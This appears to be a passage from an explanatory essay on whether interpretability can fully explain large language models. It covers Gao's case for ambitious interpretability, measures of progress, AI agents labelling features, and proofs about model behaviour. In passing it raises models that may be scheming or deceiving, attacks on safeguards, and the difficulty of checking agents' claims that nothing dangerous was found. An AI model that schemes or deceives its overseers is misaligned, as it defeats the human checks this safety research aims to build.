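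Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on such work "roughly nonexistent". That was harsh at the time, and later audits of Claude models have made it wrong about practical uses, but it is still a fair challenge to anyone who expects complete explanations of large models soon.

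### Which inputs an explanation has to cover

An explanation of a model is faithful only for some set of inputs, and a short explanation is easier to find when that set is smaller. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks whether researchers might be able to explain a model separately on each of many small regions of data without having any explanation that holds for all of them. These separate explanations would be useful as long as people could tell which one applied to a given input and every input was covered.

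The parts of a model that researchers haven't explained are likely to be the ones that matter for safety. testingthewaters suggests inventing a random process with hidden states, showing a model a list of observations from it, and asking for the next one. The model has to work out the rule as it reads, so no label that researchers found using ordinary web text would describe that rule. Researchers might still explain how the model learns rules in general, as Olsson and colleagues did for the simple case of repeating a sequence. testingthewaters would also test system prompts and the written constitutions that some developers train models to follow, because late training gives these texts an unusual influence.

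How much of a model people understand is hard to express as one number, because the same description could cover nearly everything the model does with encyclopaedia articles but very little of what it does during an attack on its safeguards.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's papers about GPT-4's dictionary and sparse transformers, wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after DeepMind's announcement. He compares partial methods to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, but the results together can mislead, and opening a debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He expects a fuller view to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model may be scheming.

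His other argument is that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future systems. DeepMind's post assumes that the first dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. If they aren't, knowledge of general principles should stay useful longer than methods tuned to today's models.

Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. One test replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient under much stricter interventions than the usual ablations. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can devise. He means this as encouragement, since it leaves plenty of room to improve, but it also shows how far the field was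 from complete understanding in December 2025.

Since then, Tigges and colleagues have substituted simulations for single neurons, and these worked fairly well at strong activations. That was an easier version of Gao's first test, because the rest of the network still ran on its real activations. Replacing all the neurons at once would let the errors add up.

Circuits have become simpler too. The one that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between two names has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao says his team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but only in models trained to be sparse, which he admits makes the comparison difficult. He hopes the next step will be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Even if both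 steps succeeded, many more would remain before researchers could build an interpretable frontier model. Gao says that full understanding might not be possible, but that the potential benefits justify trying.

### AI agents as readers

The best reason to think the task might become feasible is that AI agents may be able to do most of it. They already write descriptions of neurons and run experiments to check them, and Cammarata wants to test explanations of circuits on the same scale. If each feature took a minute, 10,000 agents would need about ten weeks to label the billion features that Amodei suggested. Connections between features would take much longer, but this kind of labour is getting cheaper.

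Agents don't remove the problem of length, though. Nobody can read a billion labels, so people would ask the agents for summaries, which would leave things out for the reasons Hendrycks and Hiscott gave. People could ask follow-up questions and have the agents search for hidden structure that might change an answer. Whether people would then understand the model or merely trust the agents depends on how well they could check the answers. They could check some answers by predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs or by changing its activations. A claim that the agents had found nothing dangerous would be much harder to check.

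A proof could help with that last case. A computer can check a proof far too long for anyone to read, so agents might one day extend the approach of Gross and colleagues to larger networks and prove that a model never behaves in a particular way. Someone would first have to define that behavior exactly, which is hard for deception, and the proof would still have to take much less computation than running the model on every input. If this worked, people would have the guarantee they wanted from complete understanding, even if nobody understood the model.
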